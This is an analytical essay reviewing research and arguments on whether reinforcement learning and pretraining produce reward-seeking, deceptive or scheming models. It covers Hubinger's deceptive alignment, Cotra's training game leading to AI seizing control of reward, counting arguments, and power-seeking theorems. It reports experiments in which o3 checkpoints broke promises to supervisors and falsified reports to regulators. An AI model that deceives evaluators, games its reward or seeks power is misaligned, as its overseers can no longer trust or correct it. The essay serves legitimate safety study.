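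In both experiments, the Price equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. For the suggestions, the final estimates were within 0.033 of the measured values, and for the internal features, the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98. Some of this agreement is expected, because the equation is an identity and calculating ω requires the model from after the update. The equation can attribute a change in a trait to selection, but it cannot forecast what training will do next, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge.

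### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Forecasting requires assumptions about how behaviours improve and spread. The forum post *Physics of RL* (2026) proposes some for reward-seeking, which it loosely defines as habitually reasoning about how to get reward and then acting on that reasoning. For each type of task, the post's model gives a network a probability of reward-seeking, a success rate when it seeks reward, and a success rate when it relies on habits specific to the task. Both success rates improve with practice and can reach 100%.

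Reward-seeking therefore spreads only while it succeeds more often than the habits do. If the habits reach 100% success first, no difference in reward remains and selection stops. On a single type of task, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a large advantage and the habits improve slowly, or if the model gets better at reward-seeking much faster than at the habits.

Training on many types of task changes this because some lessons transfer. Suppose each update towards reward-seeking on one task has a tenth of its effect on every other task. With 101 types of task, the tendency then grows 11 times as fast on each of them. Habits that don't transfer at all grow no faster than before. The post finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more types of task it takes for reward-seeking to become dominant, and that the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.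 Simulations in which the tasks differed gave similar results. If real training works this way, developers who add variety to make a model more generally capable could also strengthen selection for reward-seeking.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the habits do. The post presents this as a hypothesis and calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including the strict division between attempts that involve reward-seeking and those that don't. In the comments, one reader objected that the model ignores how difficult learning is. If reward-seeking works only by relying on the habits for each task, further improving the habits might be more effective.

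*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training setups and models, and they argue that quantitative measurements would give people common ground for testing what are still mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

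### Measuring reward-seeking during training

It is hard to tell whether a model is reward-seeking from its behaviour in training. If the grader (the process that scores the model's answers) rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader:

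1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, using about 20 million tokens for each copy.
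3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each one used a given style. If the copies tended to follow the grader's supposed preference, that counted as reward-seeking.

The documents described what each authority preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. Swapping the preferences mattered because, in earlier tests with one authority at a time, models often treated the other authorities as having the same preferences.

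Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations and three neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the models had to choose between two authorities and neither was the grader, their choices changed much less over training, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

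A second test replaced code style with honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
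| The grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewards multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task. The large effect therefore came from the documents that said the grader rewards honesty, which made the model much more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's summary for OpenAI, reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

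To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in tests. The one based on GPT-OSS-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

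These experiments show that reinforcement learning can change what a model responds to, but they don't measure how strong the selection was, because nobody reported how much extra reward grader-following earned during the o3 run. Grader-following may have earned much more on tasks with flawed tests, in which case even weak selection would explain the trend. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward as an end from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

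The trend may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it suggests that the amount or kind of reinforcement learning matters, as we would expect if reward-seeking has to outcompete other ways of earning the same reward.

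## Arguments that training produces deceptive or reward-gaming models

The best-known arguments for expecting dangerous motives in trained models predate experiments like the o3 study. They rest on premises about what training favours, and most include a premise about how low the loss or how high the reward gets. To test each argument, we can replace "training reaches the lowest loss" with "training ends close to the lowest loss the architecture allows", make the same change for the highest reward, and check whether the conclusion still follows.

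### Three models that behave alike in training

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that deceptive alignment (doing well in training only as a means to some other goal) is the default outcome of machine learning. The talk builds on a 2019 paper he wrote with colleagues. Deceptive alignment is narrower than dishonesty. A language model might reproduce a common programming bug even though it could write the correct code, but that doesn't mean it has a hidden goal.

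The argument assumes that developers will eventually train on tasks so varied and difficult that a model can do well only if it fully understands what they want. In one experiment with the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right and not to get the coin. Developers can fix this by moving the coin. Hubinger imagines them continuing to fix such mistakes until none are left. Three kinds of model would then perform equally well:

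- An internally aligned model has the goal that the developers want it to have.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and does what the developers want so that training doesn't change it.

Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about three people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ wants the same things as God, Martin Luther studies the Bible to find out what to do, and Blaise Pascal obeys it to stay out of hell.

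Developers can't tell these models apart by their behaviour in training, so which one they get depends on inductive bias. Hubinger considers two cases that differ in path dependence, meaning how much the final model depends on the route training takes.

### If all runs end at the same kind of model

With low path dependence, similar training runs all arrive at essentially the same solution. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view, partly because of grokking and the experiments by Mingard and colleagues. The argument then goes:

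1. Only a model that fully understands what the developers want can have the lowest training loss.
2. Training reaches the set of models with the lowest loss.
3. That set includes internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned models.
4. Training picks the simplest model in the set, roughly the one whose algorithm takes the fewest bits to specify.
5. The simplest deceptive model is simpler than the simplest aligned one.
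6. Therefore, training produces a deceptive model.

The argument for premise 5 is that all three kinds of model need about the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals. An internally aligned model's weights must specify everything the developers want, while a corrigibly aligned model's weights must specify a reliable way to find that out. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out what the developers want when it needs to. Its advantage in simplicity therefore grows as the developers' wishes get more complicated.

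Only premise 2 requires low loss. Suppose the developers want a model to follow a main rule, which takes 300 bits to specify, and 1,000 exceptions, which take 10 bits each. A deceptive goal takes 500 bits, and ignoring one exception raises the average loss by 0.000001 nats. At exactly the lowest loss, an internally aligned model needs 10,300 bits for its goal, so the deceptive model is much simpler. But if training can end 0.001 nats above the lowest loss, it could also produce a model that has learned only the main rule, whose goal takes just 300 bits.

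With other numbers, the deceptive model would still be simpler. But once we allow a gap between the model's loss and the minimum, the complexity of a non-deceptive goal no longer has to grow with every exception, so the argument needs a new premise that the simplest model within the gap is deceptive. A model that has learned only the main rule would get the exceptions wrong, so it isn't fully aligned, but it wouldn't be deceptive.

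An ideal Bayesian learner with a trillion tokens would learn the exceptions anyway, because each one would reduce the total loss by a million nats and require only 10 bits. But it would be extremely sensitive to any difference in loss between the aligned and deceptive models, whose losses premise 3 treats as equal. Hubinger concedes that a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning to get from its own goal to what the developers want. If that reasoning uses up capacity and makes its predictions slightly worse, the higher loss could outweigh the model's simplicity. Hubinger gives 10,000 bits as an example of a strong bias towards deception. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, a loss difference of only 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats per token would cancel that bias. An equally small difference in the other direction would help the deceptive model just as much.

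So simplicity can determine the outcome only if the losses are almost exactly equal, or if training is insensitive to small differences between them. But the less sensitive training is, the less reason there is to think it reaches the lowest loss.

This calculation uses pretraining data. Hubinger guessed, without much confidence, that pretraining alone would not make language models deceptive, because predicting text is a simple objective. Reinforcement learning for something like human approval gives the model a more complicated objective and much less data, so simplicity could matter more there.

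### If the path matters

With high path dependence, runs that fit the training data equally well can end at very different models. As evidence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that researchers fine-tuned on the same data, which sometimes behaved very differently on new tasks. The argument for deception in this case is:

1. Early in training, the model learns rough proxies for what the developers want, such as going right in CoinRun.
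2. Gradient descent makes the changes that improve performance fastest. Better proxies and better knowledge of the world both have diminishing returns, so they develop together, and the model understands its own training process before its proxies are perfect.
3. The model then knows more about what the developers want than its proxies reflect, so a change that puts this knowledge to use improves performance.
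4. Making the model aligned takes many small corrections, with diminishing returns.
5. Making it deceptive takes one simple change, which is to turn its existing proxies into long-term goals. The model then sees that it should do what the developers want for now, and uses everything it knows about their wishes.
6. After this change, the model's goals no longer affect its performance in training, so training stops correcting them.
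7. Therefore, training tends to produce a deceptive model.

Premise 4 applies to corrigible alignment too. Hubinger compares a corrigibly aligned model to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. That rule is simple, but it fails if a human raised the duckling, and it then needs further corrections.

In a footnote, Hubinger says the analysis assumes that the model's behaviour converges in training. If training stops earlier, it never makes the last corrections, which could strengthen the argument. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 and the model gets 0.90 because its proxies are rough. Each correction to the proxies removes a fixed share of the remaining shortfall, while becoming deceptive would remove all of it. If training makes no change that adds less than 0.02, corrections could stop while becoming deceptive would still add enough reward for training to make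 that change.

| Share of shortfall each correction removes | Corrections made | Shortfall left | Gain from next correction | Gain from becoming deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Half | 2 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Nine tenths | 1 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

In the first two rows, the next correction is too small for training to make, but becoming deceptive is still worth enough. In the last row, one correction does most of the work and neither change is worth enough, so the model ends up with slightly wrong proxies and no deception. A gap therefore strengthens the argument only if alignment really does take many small corrections. (The sharp cutoff is a simplification, since real training makes small gains slowly instead of ignoring them.)

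The table also assumes that training can make the model deceptive in one step, and this may be the weakest part of the argument. Gradient descent would take each small step towards deception only if that step improved performance. When someone asked whether the change to corrigible alignment could be gradual, Hubinger answered that a new circuit could slowly take over from the old proxies as it outperformed them. This is less clear for deception, because a goal that extends only slightly further into the future might give the model no reason to act aligned during training, and then the intermediate changes would not improve performance. If training ended on a plateau, like the long one in Sahasrabudhe's experiment, the model would keep its rough proxies.

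Premise 6 is also less certain if training doesn't settle. Hubinger describes the deceptive model as a stable equilibrium, apart from changes due to regularisation. But the weights of language models keep moving late in training, so a goal that has no effect on the loss might drift, though not necessarily towards a better one.

### The training game

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, makes an argument that doesn't depend on a tie between aligned and deceptive models. It imagines a company that trains a very capable model, called Alex, with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. People score much of its behaviour. Alex plays the training game if it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators while knowingly going against their intentions whenever that earns more reward. The argument has four premises:

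1. Training makes the model a capable, creative planner.
2. The model understands its situation, including how its evaluators decide on scores.
3. In some training situations, deceiving the evaluators earns more reward than being honest.
4. Training produces the behaviour that earns the most reward.

Cotra concludes that training produces a model that plays the training game. She then argues that when such models do most research and people can no longer follow their work, the models could best get reward by taking control of the reward, and that most other motives would also lead them to seek control. This last step is about behaviour in new situations, so a model's failure to get the maximum reward in training doesn't bear on it directly.

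To support premise 3, Cotra points out that evaluators are sometimes wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have received more reward by hiding the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun. A model could also improve what evaluators notice, such as a supply chain's daily efficiency, while worsening what they rarely check, such as how well the supply chain works during a shortage.

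Premise 4 concerns whether training reaches the optimum. Cotra writes that honesty can do as well as playing the training game only if training contains no situation in which the model could realise that dishonesty would get more reward. If there are even a few such situations, the best overall strategy is to play the training game and watch for them. This is right about the best strategy, but a finite training run may not find it.

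In the *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra argues that expecting a powerful model not to play the training game amounts to claiming to understand "a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal". She would be more reassured if researchers could repeatedly predict such failures. For example, they might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead.

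In the puzzle-game experiments, reinforcement learning was more likely to miss a behaviour if the model rarely tried it at the start. This helps researchers predict one kind of training failure, which partly meets Cotra's challenge. But that failure helps keep a model honest only if the model rarely tries deception and training is fairly short.

If the difference in reward is small, there is also no need to identify a bias in gradient descent, because the run may end before the difference has much effect. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance of deceiving its evaluators when it has the opportunity. Suppose also that training raises the log-odds of deception in proportion to its average advantage, and that an average advantage of 0.1 raises them by 5 over the full run.

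| Opportunities for deception | Share of tasks | Extra reward on those tasks | Average advantage | Chance of deception after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are often badly wrong | 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 100 kinds of small, rare mistake | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.6% |
| One kind of small, rare mistake | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.005% |

Cotra's conclusion holds in the first row, even though this run ends well short of the optimum. In the last row, training hardly changes the model. As the middle row shows, a general strategy of playing the training game could spread faster than separate tricks because it benefits from all 100 kinds of mistake at once. The figures could be too low for algorithms that divide rewards by their spread, because dividing this way can magnify small differences.

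Cotra partly accepts this in *Appendices*. She considers the idea that telling the truth is easier or more natural for a network than deception, and says honesty could possibly win out if it earned almost as much reward. But she expects it to earn significantly less, because people have large blind spots. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much extra reward deception earns in practice. Someone who thinks it earns a lot can accept that training stops well short of the optimum and still agree with Cotra.

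A gap between the trained model and the loss minimum also changes how useful ordinary safety measures are. Developers could hire better-informed evaluators, test the model with fake opportunities to cheat, or penalise cheating they discover later. Cotra argues that these measures change which behaviour earns the most reward without removing the incentive to play the training game. For example, a model might learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating people are likely to discover. At the optimum, reducing the number of opportunities to cheat isn't enough, because a few are as bad as many. In a finite run it could help a lot, as the difference between the first two rows suggests.

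*Appendices* warns that trying to do this by making the training tasks more varied could make things worse, because a model that keeps meeting unfamiliar tasks may do better by working out how to get the most reward than by following simple habits such as being helpful and honest.

Cotra also considers whether a model might learn to avoid clever tricks while it is still bad at them and then keep avoiding them, just as most children who are caught stealing grow up to be honest even when they could get away with theft. *Appendices* replies that the model could pick up many other habits that happen to work early on, and that even an aversion to tricks probably wouldn't survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. It adds that a pretrained model, unlike a child, may already understand reward well enough to start pursuing it almost immediately. The claim that the aversion wouldn't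 survive is much weaker if the rewards for deception are small or rare.

### Counting arguments

Counting arguments compare how many models of each kind would do well in training. Belrose and Pope quote a version from Carlsmith, who calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward.
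2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So, in some sense, more schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

This comparison covers only models that get high reward, so its premise about loss is that training ends at one of them. Allowing a gap between the trained model and the loss minimum adds models to the comparison but doesn't clearly change which kind is more common. For example, suppose that a goal consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. A non-schemer can have only one goal if it has to get all 20 right, or any of 211 if it can get up to two wrong. A schemer can have any of the 1,048,576 possible goals in either case. With two errors allowed, schemers still outnumber non-schemers by about 5,000 to one, down from about a million to one.

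Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that these numbers are no evidence about training, because the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They use the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get every training example right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions get most other problems wrong. A counting argument would therefore predict that the network can't add pairs of numbers it hasn't seen, but such networks do generalise.

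Networks can generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing poorly on held-out examples. These networks had almost perfect accuracy in training but did no better than chance on a test. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well, yet ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% test accuracy.

Belrose and Pope argue that both arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. They also doubt that a network has a separate part for its goal that training could fill with almost anything. In their view, which they call goal reductionism, a network learns habits that depend on the context, and a goal is just a way of describing the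 resulting behaviour, so there is no list of possible goals for training to select from.

The addition example is less damaging to Hubinger's version, which gives more weight to models that take fewer bits to specify. A rule that gets at least half of all addition problems wrong has at most a 1 in 2⁹⁹² chance of getting 992 randomly chosen training problems right. Fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ rules take less than 900 bits to specify, so it is extremely unlikely that any of the bad rules among them fits the training examples. Ordinary addition takes far fewer than 900 bits, so a count weighted by simplicity correctly predicts that the network will generalise.

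The same calculation doesn't rule out a schemer. It applies to test problems from the same source as the training examples, and a schemer would behave well on those. The schemer would misbehave only in a recognisably different situation, such as one where nobody could stop it, and a rule for recognising that situation might be short.

Belrose and Pope also object to simplicity arguments for scheming. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely networks short descriptions", then calling schemers simple merely assumes that they are likely. If it means something else, we need evidence that training favours that kind of simplicity. They think that what is known about inductive bias counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle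 signs that it could succeed.

A later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, takes a position in between, arguing that we can't say how likely a goal is without knowing how training selects it. The post compares this to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer depends on how we pick the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle.

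In the comments, a reader replied that almost any reasonable way of sampling minds would make friendly ones rare unless someone deliberately built friendliness into the sampling. The post's author, unlike Belrose and Pope, granted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thought they provide less the more they depart from how developers train models. As an example, the author suggested that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might not give it legs, yet evolution often produces legs.

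This middle position seems right to me. A counting argument can be a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it can't support a high probability of scheming without evidence about inductive bias. How close training gets to the lowest loss makes little difference to either point.

### Whether a trained model would want reward

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model want reward. In this account, reward changes the model's weights, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. This can produce habits for different contexts without a general desire for reward. A cleaning robot might learn to grab trash whenever it sees some, without knowing that reward exists.

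Turner's objection applies even if training reaches a loss minimum, because a model could earn the highest possible reward through the right collection of habits. If training stops short of the minimum, a somewhat wider range of habits is possible, because they don't have to fit every situation perfectly.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, accept that reward can shape a model without becoming its goal, but argue that we can still predict something about which goals will emerge. They use "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside a model that influences its actions. A pattern is fit if it leads to behaviour that makes the pattern more influential in the model that developers deploy. To assess fitness, they draw a causal diagram, trace what each pattern would lead the model to do, and see how much that would increase the pattern's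 influence.

In their example, a coding agent's reward depends on how many tests its program passes and on a score from a reward model. A desire to pass only the correct tests isn't maximally fit, because the agent could earn more by also passing tests that contain mistakes and pleasing the reward model. If reward is all that matters for selection, three kinds of motivation can be maximally fit:

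- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to gaining influence in the deployed model.
- A schemer wants something that it can get only after gaining that influence, such as long-term power.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motivations that together produce the behaviour with the highest reward.

A kludge of narrow habits is close to what Turner describes. Mallen and Shlegeris think that varied training makes this less likely, because more general motivations carry over to new kinds of task and narrow habits don't. But if developers calculate reward in only a handful of ways, one habit for each might be enough.

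The highest possible reward therefore doesn't determine the motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to reach it anyway, partly because many models probably never try some kinds of cheating that would earn more. They treat fitness as a "crucial but not overriding factor" and combine it with what they call implicit priors, meaning everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely. These include:

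- Pretraining on human text, which still strongly influences how models behave after reinforcement learning.
- Simplicity, which may favour fitness-seekers and schemers because one general motivation can cover every context.
- Speed, which may favour habits over fitness-seeking, and fitness-seeking over scheming, because they require less reasoning.
- The number of possible goals, which favours schemers over fitness-seekers.

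Mallen and Shlegeris compare predicting a model's motivations to Bayesian inference. A prediction should account for both the prior and the strength of selection, instead of assuming that the fittest motivation wins. In the training-game example, the 1% starting chance of deception is the prior, and only strong selection overcomes it. The motivations that developers intend might therefore survive even if they don't earn the highest reward, perhaps supplemented by a few less influential bad habits where they fall short. More training would weaken the influence of pretraining, but Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect it to remove every prior.

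Fitness also differs somewhat from reward, because developers usually test a model before they deploy it and may retrain it if they don't like the results. For instance, they could credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, while a schemer might refuse because it wants to be deployed. Testing could therefore favour schemers over reward-seekers. But a schemer might also lose influence by sacrificing reward for its own plans or by mistaking a test for a real opportunity.

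The main weakness Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge here is path dependence. A model penalised early in training for a crude form of cheating might never try a subtler form that would get more reward. The diagram describes a single period of training and leaves out that kind of history. They think strong path dependence is somewhat plausible and would make their model much less useful.

The table lists the premise about loss or reward in each position and how a gap affects it.

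| Argument | Premise about loss or reward | Effect of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, all runs end at the same kind of model | Training reaches the models with the lowest loss and picks the simplest | Weaker, because a simple but slightly wrong goal may now be simpler than a deceptive one |
| Hubinger, the path matters | Training continues until the model's behaviour is perfect | Stronger if alignment takes many small corrections, but weaker if training ends before the model becomes deceptive |
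| Cotra, the training game | Training produces the behaviour that earns the most reward | Little change if deception earns much more than honesty, but much weaker if it earns only slightly more |
| Carlsmith, counting | Training ends among the models that get high reward | Little change, because the main dispute is whether the counts predict anything |
| Turner, reward shapes habits | None, since habits could earn the highest reward | Slightly stronger, because habits no longer have to be perfect |
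| Mallen and Shlegeris, behavioural selection | Training favours fit behaviour but doesn't reach the optimum | No change, because the model already allows for a gap |

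## Arguments from ideal predictors and optimal policies

Some well-known arguments are about what a perfect text predictor would have to know, or how an agent that always earned the highest reward would act, rather than about the systems that training produces. Such an argument can be right about the optimum and still not apply to a network near it, because two systems with almost the same loss or reward can differ in the property the argument relies on.

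### What perfect prediction would take

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so learning to predict human text need not limit a language model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the primes, but a predictor given only the product must factor it to predict the primes. A predictor also has to work out in advance the results that scientists wrote down only after getting them. Predicting a person's mistakes requires understanding that person well enough to tell which mistake is coming, which the person doesn't need to do to make them.

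The predictor in these examples achieves the irreducible loss. A product determines its prime factors, so the factors add nothing to the irreducible loss, even if no computer could find them in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky did not claim that 2023 models could make such predictions.

A model could also get very close to the irreducible loss without learning to do tasks like factoring large numbers. Guessing a 150-digit prime factor adds about 340 nats to the loss. If one such example appeared in every billion tokens, a model that couldn't factor at all would have an average loss only 0.00000034 nats higher than one that could. The ideal predictor's most impressive abilities may therefore account for a tiny part of the loss.

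Commenters on the post disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". One reviewer objected that being a human has no fixed level of difficulty, since people can always get better at what they do too. Another commenter defended a narrower reading, that a model at human level could still lower its loss by becoming more capable.

The narrower claim seems right. It requires only that the loss keeps falling as ability rises past the human level, not that training reaches a minimum. A model with a large loss gap has more left to gain, but we can't infer from the claim how far any particular model will get. One reviewer pointed out that the question was losing practical relevance by 2024, because developers no longer train models only to predict human text.

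Yudkowsky further concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs thought the way humans do. The difficulty of the task alone can't settle this, because it is a claim about how a model achieves its loss. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point about confusing levels. It argues that an AI is a next-token predictor in the same sense that a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data, and that an AI is more than that in whatever senses a person is.

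### What a gap of 0.25 nats allows

With its original coefficients, the Chinchilla formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.25 nats per token above the irreducible loss. This excess equals the average KL divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on the difference in probabilities:

total variation ≤ √(KL divergence / 2).

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictors give to any set of next tokens. It is 0 if they agree exactly and 1 if they have no possible token in common. For 0.25 nats, the limit is √0.125, so the model's probabilities are off by at most about 0.35 on average.

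An average divergence of 0.25 nats per token allows large errors, and we can't tell from the loss alone how they are distributed. A model would have this divergence if, at every position, two tokens were equally likely and it gave them 81% and 19%, for a total variation distance of 0.31. It would have the same average if it predicted 39 out of 40 tokens perfectly and gave the correct fortieth token a probability of only 1 in 22,000.

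The divergences add up over longer passages. After 8 tokens the total is 2 nats and Pinsker's bound reaches 1, so it no longer rules anything out. After 1,000 tokens the total is 250 nats, which means a real passage of that length is, in geometric average, e²⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁰⁸) times as likely under the true distribution as under the model. The 2024 refit of the formula reduces the gap to 0.16 nats per token, which still gives 160 nats over 1,000 tokens.

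We therefore can't assume that a model close to the ideal predictor on each token would write the same long plan or proof as the ideal predictor. These figures are also averages over human-written text, but a model writing a long answer continues its own text, where the gap could be larger.

A model could diverge a lot from human text and still be just as useful, for example by writing "big" where people usually write "large".

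### Solomonoff induction and malign predictions

Solomonoff induction, an even more idealised way to predict, starts with every computer program that might have produced the data. As Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit in its description. The method discards the programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote among the rest.

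This method achieves extremely low loss. If a program of 1,000 bits generates the data, the total loss is at most 1,000 × ln 2 (about 693) nats, however long the sequence. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because it involves infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output.

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the predictions could nevertheless be malign, meaning that someone with other goals could control them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

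1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of those universes.
2. Some of these beings work out that people elsewhere might use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions.
3. The beings make some easily located part of their universe display the same data that those people have observed so far. A program that simulates the universe and reads out that part then fits the data perfectly.
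4. At an important moment, the beings switch to whatever prediction serves their own goals.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of asking the predictor what someone would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, so that people can use the answer without waiting. If the beings control this important prediction, they choose the advice that people receive.

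Whether they control it depends on the programs' weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest program needs 400 bits to describe our physics and 300 to locate our sensor, while the beings' program needs 650 bits in total. The beings' program then has 2⁵⁰ times the weight. More data doesn't help, because both programs predict everything correctly until the switch. The limit on total loss doesn't help either. Putting 99.99% of the probability on a wrong answer adds only 9.2 nats of loss, so a predictor could make this mistake many times, including on the predictions that matter most, and still have a total loss below 693 nats and an extremely low average loss.

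Many people have disputed the argument. For example, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* says that it has never made sense to the writer. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes a partial change of mind by Wyeth, who used to think that Solomonoff induction simply reasons correctly. On that view, if it concludes that it may be in a simulation whose controllers will interfere, we should take the possibility seriously too, and the interference is not really an attack.

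A more practical difficulty is that any real version of the method must limit how long programs can run, and a simulation of a universe with intelligent life may exceed that limit. Beings in a simulation that did fit would have to predict the predictor's behaviour with less computation than the predictor has.

A small loss gap does little to make Christiano's conclusion more likely for a trained network. The argument depends on which programs the predictor considers, and a network could be 0.0001 nats above the irreducible loss without simulating anyone. But a small gap doesn't rule out a similar failure. A network with a goal of its own could predict well for a trillion tokens and deliberately get one wrong, raising its average loss by too little to measure. That would be a form of deceptive alignment, and whether it arises depends on the inductive bias of training, not on the Solomonoff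 prior.

### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

The best-known argument about ideal action concerns power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. An optimal policy earns the highest total reward, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's value by a discount factor γ. They define the power of a state s as

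((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s)).

V*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent would earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't influence. The average is over many possible reward functions, so a state gives an agent a lot of power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

Suppose one action leads to a single final outcome and another leads to a choice of three others. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so an optimal agent takes the second action with probability 3/4. If that distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the position after the first action has power 0.5, the expected value of one draw, and the position after the second has power 0.75, the expected value of the highest of three draws.

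If the agent isn't optimal, the result depends on where it makes its errors. Suppose it chooses directly among the four final outcomes and tends to pick better ones. By symmetry, the probability that it ends at one of the last three is still 3/4, even if it picks at random.

Errors in the first action do matter. Let D be the best reward available after the second action minus the reward after the first. Suppose the agent takes the second action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D/T)), where a larger T means more noise.

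| Noise T | Average probability of the second action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 51% |

As the noise grows, the probability of each action approaches 50%. But a nearly optimal agent behaves much like an optimal one. An agent that always gets within 0.05 of the best available reward must take the second action in 70% of draws and the first in 20%, while either action is good enough in the other 10%.

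Turner and colleagues' theorems are about all the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states, and do not require the rewards to be random. If the four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements, and the second action is optimal in 18 of them. The theorems give conditions under which at least half of the arrangements favour the action that keeps more options open, whatever rewards we start with.

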